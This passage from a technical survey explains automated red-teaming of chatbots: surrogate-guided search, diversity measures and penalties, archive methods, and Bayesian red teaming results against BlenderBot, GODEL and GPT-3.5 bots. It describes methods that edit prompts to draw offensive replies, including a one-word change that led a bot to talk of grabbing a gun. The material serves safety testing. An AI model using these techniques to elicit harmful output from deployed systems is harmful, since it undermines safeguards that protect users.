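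ENS's behaviour is easiest to see in their toy problem, which has 500 points scattered over a square. Every point near the centre or a corner was a target, with about 100 targets in the middle and about 100 in the corners. Each search started at the centre and had 200 queries. The two-step lookahead search worked through the central targets and hardly ever reached the corners. ENS used its early queries on the edges of the central group and some of the corners, left many near-certain targets for the end, and found about 40 more targets than the two-step search.

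Jiang and colleagues also ran it on real data. One pool held 118,678 known alloys, 4% of which can form metallic glass. The others came from drug discovery, where they ran 120 searches, each for compounds that act on a particular biological target. They ran every search with two different numerical descriptions of the compounds. The table gives the average number of finds. The random figures are calculated from the share of sought items in each pool.

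| Search | Queries | Random | Greedy | Two steps ahead | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic glasses | 900 | 36 | 798 | 802 | 815 |
| Drugs, first description | 500 | under 8 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, second description | 500 | under 8 | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS beat the greedy rule by 2% on the alloys and by 5% and 8% on the drugs. Changing the description of the compounds mattered more than changing the search rule, which suggests that a red team should improve its embedding before its lookahead.

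The drug experiments also included a search method that fitted the same surrogate only once, after labelling a random 5% of the pool, about 5,000 compounds. It then tested the 500 compounds most likely to be hits, and found 189 hits with the first description and 134 with the second. The greedy method, which updated its predictions after every query, found about 1.5 and 1.9 times as many with a tenth of the labels.

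ENS explores more when its query budget is larger. On the alloys, a search with a budget of 100 queries found 94.5 glasses. A search with a budget of 900 had found only 89.0 after 100 queries, fewer than the greedy rule's 90.8, because it was still exploring. A red team that may lose access or stop early should therefore set the budget to the number of queries it expects to make.

Red teams prefer to send tests in batches because updating after every query is slow when answers take time. In ten of the drug searches, ENS found 295 compounds when choosing one at a time. With batches of 100, which left only five rounds of learning, the best batch version found 264. The greedy rule had a larger drop, from 270 to 208. Jiang and colleagues proved that in the worst cases the loss grows almost in proportion to batch size, but in these searches the best version found only about 5% fewer compounds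 with batches of 50.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for planning or to change its objective. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate a policy that plans ahead, so the planning need not run at every step. Under a simple count of targets, the hundredth rephrasing of a known failure is worth as much as a new kind of failure, so *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) rewards varied finds instead.

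### Where prediction breaks

A forecast's accuracy depends on the embedding it uses. In another image experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the embeddings came from a network trained to recognise kinds of object. Searches of a pool of 6.8 million images recovered 68% of the monster truck examples and 79% of the blackberry examples, but only 9% of the examples of the colour "electric blue". The network had learned to group images by object, not colour, so blue things were scattered across the embedding. Even 9% was far better than random choice, which would have found almost none.

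They found the same problem in text. Of 14 million sentences from book reviews, 3.2% contained spoilers, which a general-purpose embedding spread almost evenly through its space. The researchers think the embedding grouped sentences by the book's subject. Searching still found about ten times as many spoilers as random choice, but the classifiers trained during the search were no better than ones trained on random labels.

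The same problem would arise for the chatbot that abandons its answer about Jupiter if the embedding grouped objections by topic, such as astronomy, geography or tax law, when the failure depends on how firmly the user objects. A red team that suspects this can add a feature for firmness, as Lee and colleagues did for offensiveness, but it has to guess the right feature before it has seen many failures.

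A poor surrogate does not always do harm. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small language models to choose which questions to put to larger ones, to estimate the larger models' average performance. When the small models were too weak for the task, this was little or no better than choosing questions at random, but not much worse. A search for failures is more vulnerable to a poor surrogate because it deliberately concentrates its queries where the surrogate predicts failures. The offensiveness ranking on GPT-3, for example, did worse than random choice. Jiang and colleagues warn that planning ahead may make matters worse if the surrogate is wrong, because the plan relies on the surrogate to predict its own later forecasts.

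Prediction is also difficult before the first failure is found, because there is little data to predict from. The searches by Garnett and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues started from one known target, and those by Coleman and colleagues from five. A red team may have none, and when failures are rare it can use many of its queries to find the first. Until then, a yes-or-no judge can only show where failures are unlikely. Graded scores help more because even a passing answer can raise the predicted chance of failure for similar inputs. With the same prior as in the earlier example, a passing score of −0.1 raises that chance for a close rephrasing from 5% to 22%.

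One failure is also not enough if failures come in several unrelated groups. In *Active Covering*, Jiang and Rostamizadeh (2021) analysed a strategy in which the searcher tests a random sample and then always tests the input closest to any known failure. Their guarantee requires the random sample to contain a failure from every group. With ten groups of equal size, a searcher needs about 29 random failures on average to see every group. If 1% of random inputs fail, that takes about 2,900 queries.

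Jiang and Rostamizadeh's analysis also shows why text is harder than a two-dimensional toy example. The strategy wastes queries on passing inputs near the edges of each group of failures. For a pool of n inputs described by D numbers, the bound on wasted queries grows roughly as n^((D−1)/D). With a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 1,000 queries if D is 2 and about 250,000 if D is 10. Sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but in their analysis the bound depends on the smaller number of dimensions along which the data actually vary. For a pool of prompts, nobody knows that number in advance.

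Some failing inputs have no similar inputs that also fail. Jiang and Rostamizadeh exclude such cases from their guarantee and say it may be unrealistic to expect any method to find them efficiently. An adaptive search can take longer to find them than random testing. Suppose an isolated failing input has a correlation of 0.9 with a neighbour that passed with a score of −0.9. In the Gaussian process from the earlier example, that one pass cuts the failing input's predicted chance of failure from 5% to about 2 in 100,000. The search will then test almost every other input first, while random testing is as likely to pick this input as any other.

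## Finding different failures instead of repeats

A search that learns from past results keeps trying prompts similar to those that already caused failures, so much of what it finds is the same failure reworded. In the earlier example with 1,000 groups, looking ahead found about 900 failures, all from one group, while greedy search found about 11 unrelated ones. If each group is one objection in a thousand wordings, the developer learns of about 11 problems from greedy search and only one from looking ahead.

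A few copies of a failure are useful because they show that it does not depend on one odd phrase, and because a developer who retrains the model needs several examples. Beyond those, a copy takes as much work to run and judge as a new failure.

### Why rewarding only success produces copies

The problem is easiest to see when a red team trains a language model to write tests and rewards it for each failure the tests cause. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that training makes rewarded tests more likely, so once the model has found a few that work, it keeps producing them. The reward is no higher for a new test than for an old one that works equally well.

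Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that a test writer's tests became more alike as it succeeded more often. The study covered three training runs, each with 24 rounds of 1,536 tests. The writer's first-attempt success rate on 26 test goals rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance between the embeddings of tests written for the same goal fell by 37% to 39%.

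To find out why tests become less diverse over successive rounds, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared successful tests with all the tests from the same round. The successful tests were more alike than the full set in all 72 rounds of the three earlier runs. In new runs, a test was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. This regularity also lets a surrogate model predict failures. A writer rewarded only for success produces more tests like those that succeeded, so each round starts from a narrower set than the one before.

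One of the new runs kept the target model fixed, as a red team testing a finished product would. After 12 rounds, or about 18,000 tests, the average distance had halved. In each of the last four rounds, between 80% and 92% of the tests began with the same four words. Retraining the target between rounds delayed this narrowing but hardly reduced it by the end. Tava ran each version only once and did not try a different reward, so the evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect.

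### Measuring variety

The usual measure of repetition is *Self-BLEU*. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. For a set of texts V,

Self-BLEU(V) = the average, over every text t in V, of BLEU(t, all the other texts in V).

A higher Self-BLEU score means more repetition. Lee and colleagues compute it from matching single words and word pairs. For example, the objections "no it is definitely Saturn" and "no it is surely Saturn" share four of their five words and two of their four word pairs, so their BLEU score is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63, or 63 on a scale of 0 to 100. A third objection, "you mixed up two gas giants", shares no words with the others and scores 0. The Self-BLEU of all three is the average of 63, 63 and 0, which is 42.

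Self-BLEU tends to rise with the size of the set, because each text has more others to match. To compare methods that find different numbers of failures, Lee and colleagues therefore calculate it on 100 failures drawn at random and average over 100 draws. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide repeats that come in small groups. If a red team had found 1,000 different failures in five wordings each, a random draw of 100 would contain only about four pairs that repeat the same failure, so the set would look almost as varied as 5,000 different failures.

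*Embedding distance* compares meaning instead. It is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. A red team can also count how many categories, topics or clusters its failures fall into. The table shows how each measure would probably treat three pairs of tests that all expose the same failure, in which the chatbot gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

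| Pair of tests | Self-BLEU | Embedding distance | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection with a single word changed | Alike | Alike | One |
| Two objections about Saturn with no words in common | Different | Alike | One |
| The same sentence about Saturn and about K2 | Alike | Further apart | One if sorted by failure, two if sorted by subject |

These disagreements also arise in practice. In Tava's run with a fixed target, embedding distance halved while a measure of overlap in three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. The tests shared so few three-word sequences from the start that this measure could hardly register a change, so a red team that relied on it would have missed that the tests were becoming more alike.

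Embedding distance is also biased, because longer texts tend to lie closer together. Before training, the average distance between tests was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of Tava's tests and about 0.20 among the longest third. The tests grew longer during training, which accounts for some of the measured loss of variety. When Tava compared only tests of similar length in the three earlier runs, the loss fell from 37–39% to 28–32%.

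Category counts are easier for a developer to interpret, but they depend on how someone defined the categories. In one of Tava's runs, the tests became more evenly spread over strategy families while those within each family became more alike. Counts also usually grow with the number of failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and the number of clusters its failures form, and presents this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but weaker models also have more failures to cluster. Sampling the same number of failures from each model, as Lee and colleagues do for Self-BLEU, would separate the two explanations.

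### Penalising overlap

The simplest way to discourage copies is to subtract a penalty from each input's score. Lee and colleagues replace the judge's score f(u) with

f(u) − λ·g(u),

where g(u) is the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far with u added to them, and λ sets the price of overlap. The program can calculate g(u) from the texts alone, without querying the target. The surrogate model therefore still has to predict only f(u). The penalty lowers the forecast by a known amount and leaves the uncertainty as it was.

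Suppose a rewording of a known failure has a predicted score of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, while an unfamiliar input has a predicted score of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.2. Subtracting λ times the overlap from the predicted score ranks the rewording higher when λ is 0.3 (0.26 against 0.24) and the unfamiliar input higher when λ is 0.5 (0.20 against 0.10). The ranking switches when λ passes one third.

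Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Lee and colleagues set a limit D on overlap and adjust λ automatically. After each batch of ten tests, the program multiplies λ by 1.01 if the Self-BLEU of all failures so far is above D, divides it by 1.01 if the score is more than one point below D, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Raising λ from 0.3 past one third takes 11 increases, or 110 queries, and doubling it takes 70, or 700 queries. A red team with a budget of a few hundred queries would need larger adjustments.

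Lee and colleagues compared the rule with eight fixed values of λ from 0 to 1. The rule kept overlap within both limits they tried, and its discovery rate was comparable to that of the fixed values. Finding a good fixed value by trial would take a full search for each candidate, or 160,000 queries for all eight at 20,000 queries per search.

Because Self-BLEU measures word overlap, a search can satisfy the penalty by finding the same failure in new words. Replacing Self-BLEU with embedding similarity would penalize these rewordings, but the search could then find the same failure in prompts about many different subjects.

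### Choosing a varied batch

A penalty based on past failures cannot prevent repeats within a batch, because the red team chooses all the tests in a batch before it sees any of the results. If ten rewordings of one objection have the ten highest forecasts, the red team will send all ten in the same batch.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by using the surrogate's covariances. They put those of a possible batch in a table and calculate its *determinant*, a number that is large when the inputs are uncertain and unrelated and close to zero when one of them nearly duplicates another. For two inputs that each have variance 1 and have covariance c, the determinant is

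1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c².

The determinant is 0.0975 for two rewordings with a covariance of 0.95. It is 0.96 for two unlike inputs with a covariance of 0.2, so the program prefers the unlike pair. One near-duplicate also sharply lowers the determinant of a larger batch. Three inputs with pairwise covariances of 0.2 have a determinant of 0.896, but if two of them have a covariance of 0.95 with each other, it falls to about 0.09.

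The determinant doesn't reflect how likely an input is to fail, so Lee and colleagues first shortlist the 200 inputs with the highest expected improvement. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten inputs from 200, which is far too many to compare. The program instead starts with the top-ranked input and adds the others one at a time, each time choosing the input that makes the determinant largest. Because an input close to an earlier test has a low variance, this procedure also steers the batch away from areas that the search has already covered well.

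### Rewarding novelty

A model that writes tests can receive a reward for novelty during training. Hong and colleagues add two such rewards to the judge's score. One is higher when a test shares few words with earlier tests, and the other is higher when its embedding differs from theirs. Both compare the test with everything the model has written, including tests that caused no failure. Repeating a test lowers its novelty, so the model can get more reward by trying something different, even after it finds a test that causes a failure.

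Hong and colleagues first tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, by extending shortened film reviews so that it would continue them with toxic text. The writer with novelty rewards drew about as many toxic answers as one rewarded for success alone, and its tests were more varied in wording and meaning. In a second set of experiments, on models that follow instructions, it also found more failures. They tried rewarding variety in the target's answers too, but this did not produce varied tests, since a writer can draw different answers with similar tests.

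*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel et al., 2024) presents another early method. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026), it gives the test writer a goal and rewards variety in the embeddings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained test writers without a novelty reward and found that the writers settled on a few ways of framing a request. They then tried two remedies that keep the writer's choice of each word fragment random. One slightly improved variety but was hard to tune. The other kept word choices random but did not change the dominant strategy. A writer can phrase one idea in many ways, so random wording does not guarantee varied ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from those in earlier rounds, but they have not tested this.

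Some developers still judge variety by eye. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test writer trained against GPT-5 models and reports strong diversity "from qualitative inspection". A reader can tell that samples differ, but will find it hard to notice a gradual narrowing like the one Tava measured.

### Keeping the best test in each category

An *archive* stores the best test found so far of each kind. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a grid whose axes might be the risk category and the style of the request. Each cell holds one test. The program takes a stored test, rewrites it to suit some cell, runs it on the target, and keeps the new version if it does better than the test already there. For the planet example, the rows could be subjects such as astronomy and tax law, and the columns could be tones such as polite and furious. The archive would then keep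 at most one of a hundred polite objections about Saturn, and a weak test about tax law would stay until a better one for the same cell replaced it.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) points out that the original method limits variety by storing only one test per cell, and is slow because a language model compares tests in pairs. Among the successors it describes, Ferret ranks tests by a score, and Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier versions. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the idea to agents, using a grid of risk categories and styles to find prompts that lead an agent through a harmful sequence of tool calls. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with a strategy, so that developers can group the failures and decide which to fix first.

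A grid can only separate tests along the axes someone chose. If a chatbot's failures depend on how long the conversation has lasted, and no axis records this, long and short conversations will compete for the same cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups texts by their similarity instead of using a grid. This removes the need to name categories beforehand, but it again requires measuring similarity, which is difficult.

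Filling an archive also takes queries. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the language-model calls that several methods needed. Rainbow Teaming used 6,000 to prepare and then four for each test, whereas their own system, which records which strategies have worked, used 82 to prepare and 14 for each test of Llama-3.1-70B. At those rates, Rainbow Teaming uses fewer calls in total only after about 590 tests. It also succeeded on only 18% of tests, compared with 82% for their system. However, the comparison scored only success, not variety, which is the main purpose of an archive.

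### What variety costs

Requiring variety rules out some selections of tests, so it cannot raise the maximum number of failures that a query budget could find. Real searches fall well short of that maximum, so any loss in practice has to be measured. The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for three of their simpler baselines. The dialogue results are for BlenderBot-3B and Bloom's questions, with a budget of 20,000 queries. The image results are for the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a filter for sexual images as the judge and a budget of 5,000 queries.

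| Method | Dialogue: failures per 100 tests | Dialogue: Self-BLEU | Images: failures per 100 tests | Images: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8 | 51.6 | 5.5 | 53.1 |
| Few-shot generation | 7.4 | 49.6 | 6.5 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 58.9 | 47.9 | 71.1 |

Fine-tuning found the most failures in both tasks, and its failures were the most repetitive. We can't tell from Self-BLEU whether the extra failures were worth the repetition. On images, fine-tuning found about 2,400 failures and random choice about 280. Even if nearly nine in ten of the fine-tuned model's failures were copies and none of the random ones were, the two methods would have found about the same number of different failures. More failures do not always mean more repetition. On dialogue, few-shot generation and the Bayesian search that Lee and colleagues propose both found more failures than random choice,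 with less repetition.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of requiring varied tests. Their system had 1,000 tests to find failures of GPT-OSS-20B in six categories. When it was required to vary its tests and to find failures in most categories, it found 47 failures across all six. Without the variety requirement, it found 39 in four categories. Both totals exclude repeats, and they are small enough that the difference of eight could be chance.

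Without the category requirement, the system found 44 failures, almost as many as before, but in only two categories. The diversity score of its tests barely fell, from 0.81 to 0.78. A red team could therefore find many failures and score well on diversity while finding nothing in four of the six categories. Doubling the budget to 2,000 tests added only two failures to the original 47.

How much discovery rate to give up for variety depends on how the failures will be used. A developer who will retrain the model on them needs many kinds of failure and several examples of each. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target model against one of their narrow test writers. The target's failure rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one public benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of prompts unlike those the writer produced. They suspect the narrow tests caused the smaller drop, but they did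 not train a second model on varied tests to check.

If the aim is coverage, the first failure in a new category is worth more than any number in an old one, so a red team should move on once it has found a few. Covering a long list of categories takes many queries. Zhou and colleagues generate tests for 314 risk categories, and a budget of 1,000 queries would allow about three tests for each. If 1% of tests fail, the chance of finding a failure in any given category is then about 3%, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe there.

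For a release decision, one severe failure may matter more than a hundred mild ones of different kinds. A red team that has found a severe failure may want to lower λ and use some queries to test rewordings of the prompt that caused it, because a failure that persists through twenty rewordings is likely to affect more users than one that depends on an exact phrase.

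## Bayesian red teaming and its results

Lee and colleagues combine the forecast of failures, the penalty on overlap and the choice of varied batches in one algorithm, *Bayesian red teaming* (BRT). Its selection version picks test cases from a candidate pool and sends them unchanged, while its edit version replaces up to three words in an input before sending it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, use the same initials for an unrelated method that plans its tests with a tree search.

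### How the selection version runs

The program begins by sending 50 random inputs from the pool to the target and recording the judge's scores. In a pool where 0.8% of inputs fail, there is a 67% chance that none of these 50 does, so the surrogate model often has only graded passes to learn from at first. The program then repeats five steps until the query budget runs out:

1. It fits the surrogate, a Gaussian process over sentence embeddings, to at most 1,000 of the results so far.
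2. It computes the expected improvement of every untested input in the pool, after subtracting λ times the input's overlap with known failures from its predicted score.
3. It shortlists the 200 inputs with the highest values and picks ten that differ from one another.
4. It sends these ten to the target and adds the judge's scores to the record.
5. It raises λ if the failures found so far overlap more than the limit allows, and lowers λ if they overlap clearly less.

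A budget of 20,000 queries allows 1,995 rounds. To keep each round fast, the program starts each fit from the previous round's settings, so 20 small adjustments are enough. It also estimates an input's overlap from a random sample of 500 known failures and updates these estimates only every ten rounds.

The subset of 1,000 results in the first step saves the most computation. To make the subset as varied as possible, the program starts with one random past test and repeatedly adds the test least similar to those already chosen. If the record holds hundreds of polite objections about Saturn and one furious objection about tax law, the program picks the tax objection early and leaves out most of the others. Once the record exceeds 10,000 results, the program draws 10,000 at random and picks the 1,000 from those. The technique comes from an earlier paper by Lee, Moon and colleagues, *Query-Efficient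 and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

Fitting the surrogate to a subset of the results loses detail. By the end of a search with 20,000 queries, the surrogate learns from 5% of the results at a time. The program also picks the subset by text alone, ignoring the scores, so it can leave out a failure and keep a pass with similar text.

### The bar that a new test has to clear

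Lee and colleagues measure expected improvement against a reference that includes the overlap penalty. It is

the largest value, over all past tests t, of min(f(t), 0) − λ·g(t),

where f(t) is the judge's score and g(t) is the overlap. The term min(f(t), 0) is the cap that keeps a severe failure from raising the bar for milder ones.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the red team has found one failure, with a score of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.5. The cap reduces the score to 0, so the reference is 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. A new input with a predicted score of 0.2 and the same overlap has a penalised forecast of 0.05, which exceeds the reference by 0.20. Without the cap, the reference would be 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the same forecast would be 0.60 below it.

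Lee and colleagues' step-by-step listing of the algorithm has a plus sign before λ·g(t), where their main text has a minus. The plus must be a typo, like the minus sign missing from their covariance formula. With a plus, the bar in the example would be 0.15, so the new input would fall 0.10 short, and the bar would rise further as past failures overlapped more.

### Choosing an input, then editing it

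The edit version greatly enlarges the set of possible test cases. To replace a word, the program hides it and has RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps, predict substitutes. It keeps at most 40 predictions and discards those that are very improbable or a different part of speech. It considers at most 20 words of an input at a time. An input of 20 words has up to 800 variants with one word changed and about 73 million with three words changed, which is too many to forecast for every input in the pool.

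Lee and colleagues use two surrogates. The *selector* predicts, for each input in the pool, the best score that any edited version of it could reach. The *editor* predicts the score of one particular text. In each round, the program uses the selector to pick ten inputs, as in the selection version. For each input, it uses the editor to predict the score of every single-word replacement, keeps the one with the highest expected improvement, and repeats this twice from the new text. If the selected input is "I think it is Saturn", for example, the editor might predict a higher score for "I know it is Saturn". The program can consider up to 2,400 replacements for an input, but it sends only the final text to the target, so each input still uses one query.

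Both surrogates learn from the same answers. If the edited objection scores 0.6, the selector trains on the original wording with a score of 0.6, and the editor trains on the edited wording with the same score. The selector's score is approximate, because another edit might have scored higher. Replacing one word at a time can also miss two changes that work only together.

The changes can be as small as one word. In one published example, the pool contained a question about what to bring to a desert island, and BlenderBot answered that it would bring food and water. After the program changed "bring" to "grab", BlenderBot answered that it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town.

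Each version also has a variant that appends the input's offensiveness score to the embedding used by the surrogate that selects inputs. The baseline that ranks inputs by this score assumes that more offensive inputs are more likely to cause failures, whereas the surrogate can learn from the results how much the score matters and in which direction.

On the ConvAI2 pool, a full search on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card took 3 hours with selection and 13 hours with editing. With editing, that is about 2.3 seconds for each of the 20,000 queries. This time matters little if each answer costs money or a person has to judge it, but a small, fast target model could answer many random tests in the same time.

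### The main comparison

Lee and colleagues ran their main comparison on BlenderBot-3B, with five pools and 20,000 queries per search. The table gives the discovery rate (the percentage of queries that found a failure), averaged over three runs. For Bloom's questions, it also gives Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more varied failures.

| Method | Bloom's questions | Self-BLEU (Bloom) | OPT-66B's questions | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | Bot Adversarial Dialogue |
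|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8 | 51.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| Selection | 10.3 | 50.8 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 7.8 | 51.9 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
| Selection with offensiveness score | 12.4 | 50.8 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
| Few-shot generation | 7.4 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 12.0 | 58.9 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
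| Editing | 39.1 | 48.6 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
| Editing with offensiveness score | 41.2 | 46.2 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 40.2 | 66.4 |

Among Bloom's questions, selection found about 2,060 failures in 20,000 queries, compared with 160 for random choice. The fine-tuned generator found about 2,400, but only after training on the target's answers to all million questions in the pool. Selection therefore found 86% as many failures with 2% of the queries. Editing found about 7,800, the most varied of the four sets. People who checked a sample of the ConvAI2 results also found the most failures in the edited tests, although they rejected many that the judge had marked as failures.

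Bayesian red teaming compares less favourably with ranking by offensiveness, which needs no surrogate and can send all its tests at once. Ranking beat plain selection on three of the five pools. Selection with the offensiveness score beat ranking by 4.6 percentage points on Bloom's questions and 11 on OPT-66B's, but it added only 0 to 0.7 points on the three human-written pools. A red team that has a classifier for its kind of failure, and needs little compute to run it, should therefore try ranking first and use the result to decide whether a surrogate is worth the trouble.

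Plain selection did especially badly against BlenderBot on OPT-66B's questions, reaching 11.4% while ranking reached 41.5%. Plain selection reached 40.8% on the same questions against GODEL, another dialogue model, and it is unclear why BlenderBot was so much harder for it. Different limits on overlap may explain part of the gap between the two selection variants, but they can't easily explain plain selection's low rate. Plain selection had to keep Self-BLEU below 47.2 on this pool and ended at 44.3, well inside its limit. The variant with the score could go up to 52.1, and its failures scored 51.0.

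In the dialogue experiments, Lee and colleagues set each Self-BLEU limit 0.1 points below a baseline's Self-BLEU, so each method had to be slightly more varied than its baseline. The baseline was random choice for plain selection, ranking for selection with the score, and the most varied baseline for editing. The limits therefore required a small advantage in Self-BLEU, and the important result is how many failures each method still found under its limit. A red team that hasn't run the baselines would have to choose its limit some other way.

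### Why editing finds so many more

Selection can find only the failures in the pool. The ConvAI2 pool contains about 1,280 failures, so with 20,000 queries the discovery rate of selection cannot exceed 1,280 / 20,000 = 6.4%. Plain selection reached 4.3%, about two thirds of that maximum. The table gives the same calculation for all six pools on which Lee and colleagues tested BlenderBot.

| Pool | Highest rate possible with selection | Selection reached | Share of the maximum | Editing reached |
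|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 6.4% | 4.3% | 67% | 44.0% |
| DailyDialog | 8.6% | 6.1% | 71% | 37.9% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 8.8% | 7.0% | 79% | 41.3% |
| Bloom's questions | 40% | 10.3% | 26% | 39.1% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 79% | 50.2% | 63% | 65.2% |
| OPT-66B's questions | 100% | 11.4% | 11% | 70.8% |

On ConvAI2, DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, selection found fewer failures than editing mainly because the pools contained too few. Editing found about 8,800 failures on ConvAI2, almost seven times as many as the pool contained, so at least 7,500 of them were new texts created by editing. A better surrogate or acquisition function could not have closed that gap. The few-shot and fine-tuned generators also write new texts, which helps explain why they beat selection so clearly on ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues.

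By this calculation, selection was more successful on ConvAI2, where it found two thirds of the failures it could have found, than among Bloom's questions, where it found a quarter. Compared with random choice, it did better among Bloom's questions, finding 13 times as many failures there and four times as many on ConvAI2.

Bloom's pool held about 8,000 failures and selection found 2,060 of them, so the pool did not run short. Editing still found almost four times as many failures as selection, so it must also have made each query more likely to succeed. As a rough calculation, suppose an input has 100 edited versions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. The real figure is lower because versions of the same sentence behave alike, and the editor still has to pick the right one without querying the target.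 But the search can now start from an input that is close to failing and change it, instead of having to find the rare input that fails as written.

Pool size therefore matters when a red team chooses between the versions. A team that must test inputs exactly as users wrote them can only select from the pool, and it should compare its query budget with the number of failures the pool probably contains.

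### With offensive inputs removed

An offensive reply is a more interesting failure when the message that prompted it was harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, using the input classifier to remove offensive inputs from the pool. The methods that write or edit tests also had to discard any offensive text before querying the target. The table gives discovery rates against BlenderBot-3B, again with 20,000 queries.

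| Method | Bloom's questions, filtered | ConvAI2, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Selection with offensiveness score | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Few-shot generation | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Editing with offensiveness score | 15.6% | 21.2% |

Editing kept its lead, at about 26 times the random rate on both pools, but its rate fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on Bloom's questions and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. More than half of its advantage in the main comparison therefore depended on inputs that were already offensive or became so after editing. The judge read both the input and the reply, so some of those failures may be due more to the input than to BlenderBot's reply. The filtered figures are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to know how a chatbot treats polite users.

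This kind of filter can pass an edited text that contains an insult its classifier doesn't recognise. A search that tries many replacements will tend to find such texts.

Lee and colleagues repeated the filtered test on GODEL, where editing reached 16.3% and 16.9%, against 1.5% and 1.3% for random choice. The Bloom figure varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The comparison with the generators on GODEL is unreliable because the few-shot and fine-tuned results, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for BlenderBot. This is probably a copying error, since two different models are very unlikely to produce the same figures.

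### Other chatbots, GPT-3 and images

The results against GODEL with unfiltered pools follow the same pattern except on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, where editing found failures in 51.5% of tests and the fine-tuned generator in 53.5%. The generator's failures were much more repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 59.4 compared with 42.4 for editing, and it needed answers to all 63,000 inputs beforehand. On DailyDialog, editing found failures in 24.8% of tests against DialoGPT, a chatbot from 2020, compared with 13.1% for the fine-tuned generator and 1.9% for random choice.

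The most capable targets were two chatbots running on GPT-3.5, a sarcastic one called Marv and a friendly one called Friend chat. Lee and colleagues tested both with the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool and a budget of 5,000 queries.

| Method | Marv | Friend chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| Selection | 76.3% | 40.4% |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 85.4% | 40.8% |
| Selection with offensiveness score | 88.1% | 52.5% |
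| Few-shot generation | 47.2% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| Editing | 82.8% | 64.2% |

Marv fails so often that there is little room to improve on ranking, and editing did slightly worse. Friend chat is the better test, since most inputs don't make it fail. On Friend chat, editing found six times as many failures as random choice, and selection without editing found about four times as many. Lee and colleagues give no standard deviations for these two chatbots, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

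For GPT-3, the task was to continue an opening phrase, and the judge was Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for qualities such as toxicity and profanity. The budget was 10,000 queries from a pool of 100,000 phrases. Lee and colleagues took the continuations and their scores from a public dataset instead of querying GPT-3 themselves. This rules out the edit version, because an edited phrase has no recorded continuation.

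The experiment shows most clearly what the surrogate adds. Ranking phrases by their own toxicity reached 24.0%, worse than random choice at 34.1%. Selection with the surrogate reached 50.6%, and 59.1% when the surrogate also used the toxicity score. The score improved the surrogate's forecasts because the surrogate could learn how high-scoring phrases turned out, whereas ranking meant sending those phrases regardless of the results. With profanity in place of toxicity, ranking reached 19.4%, random choice 24.1%, the surrogate alone 40.4% and the surrogate with the score 46.8%.

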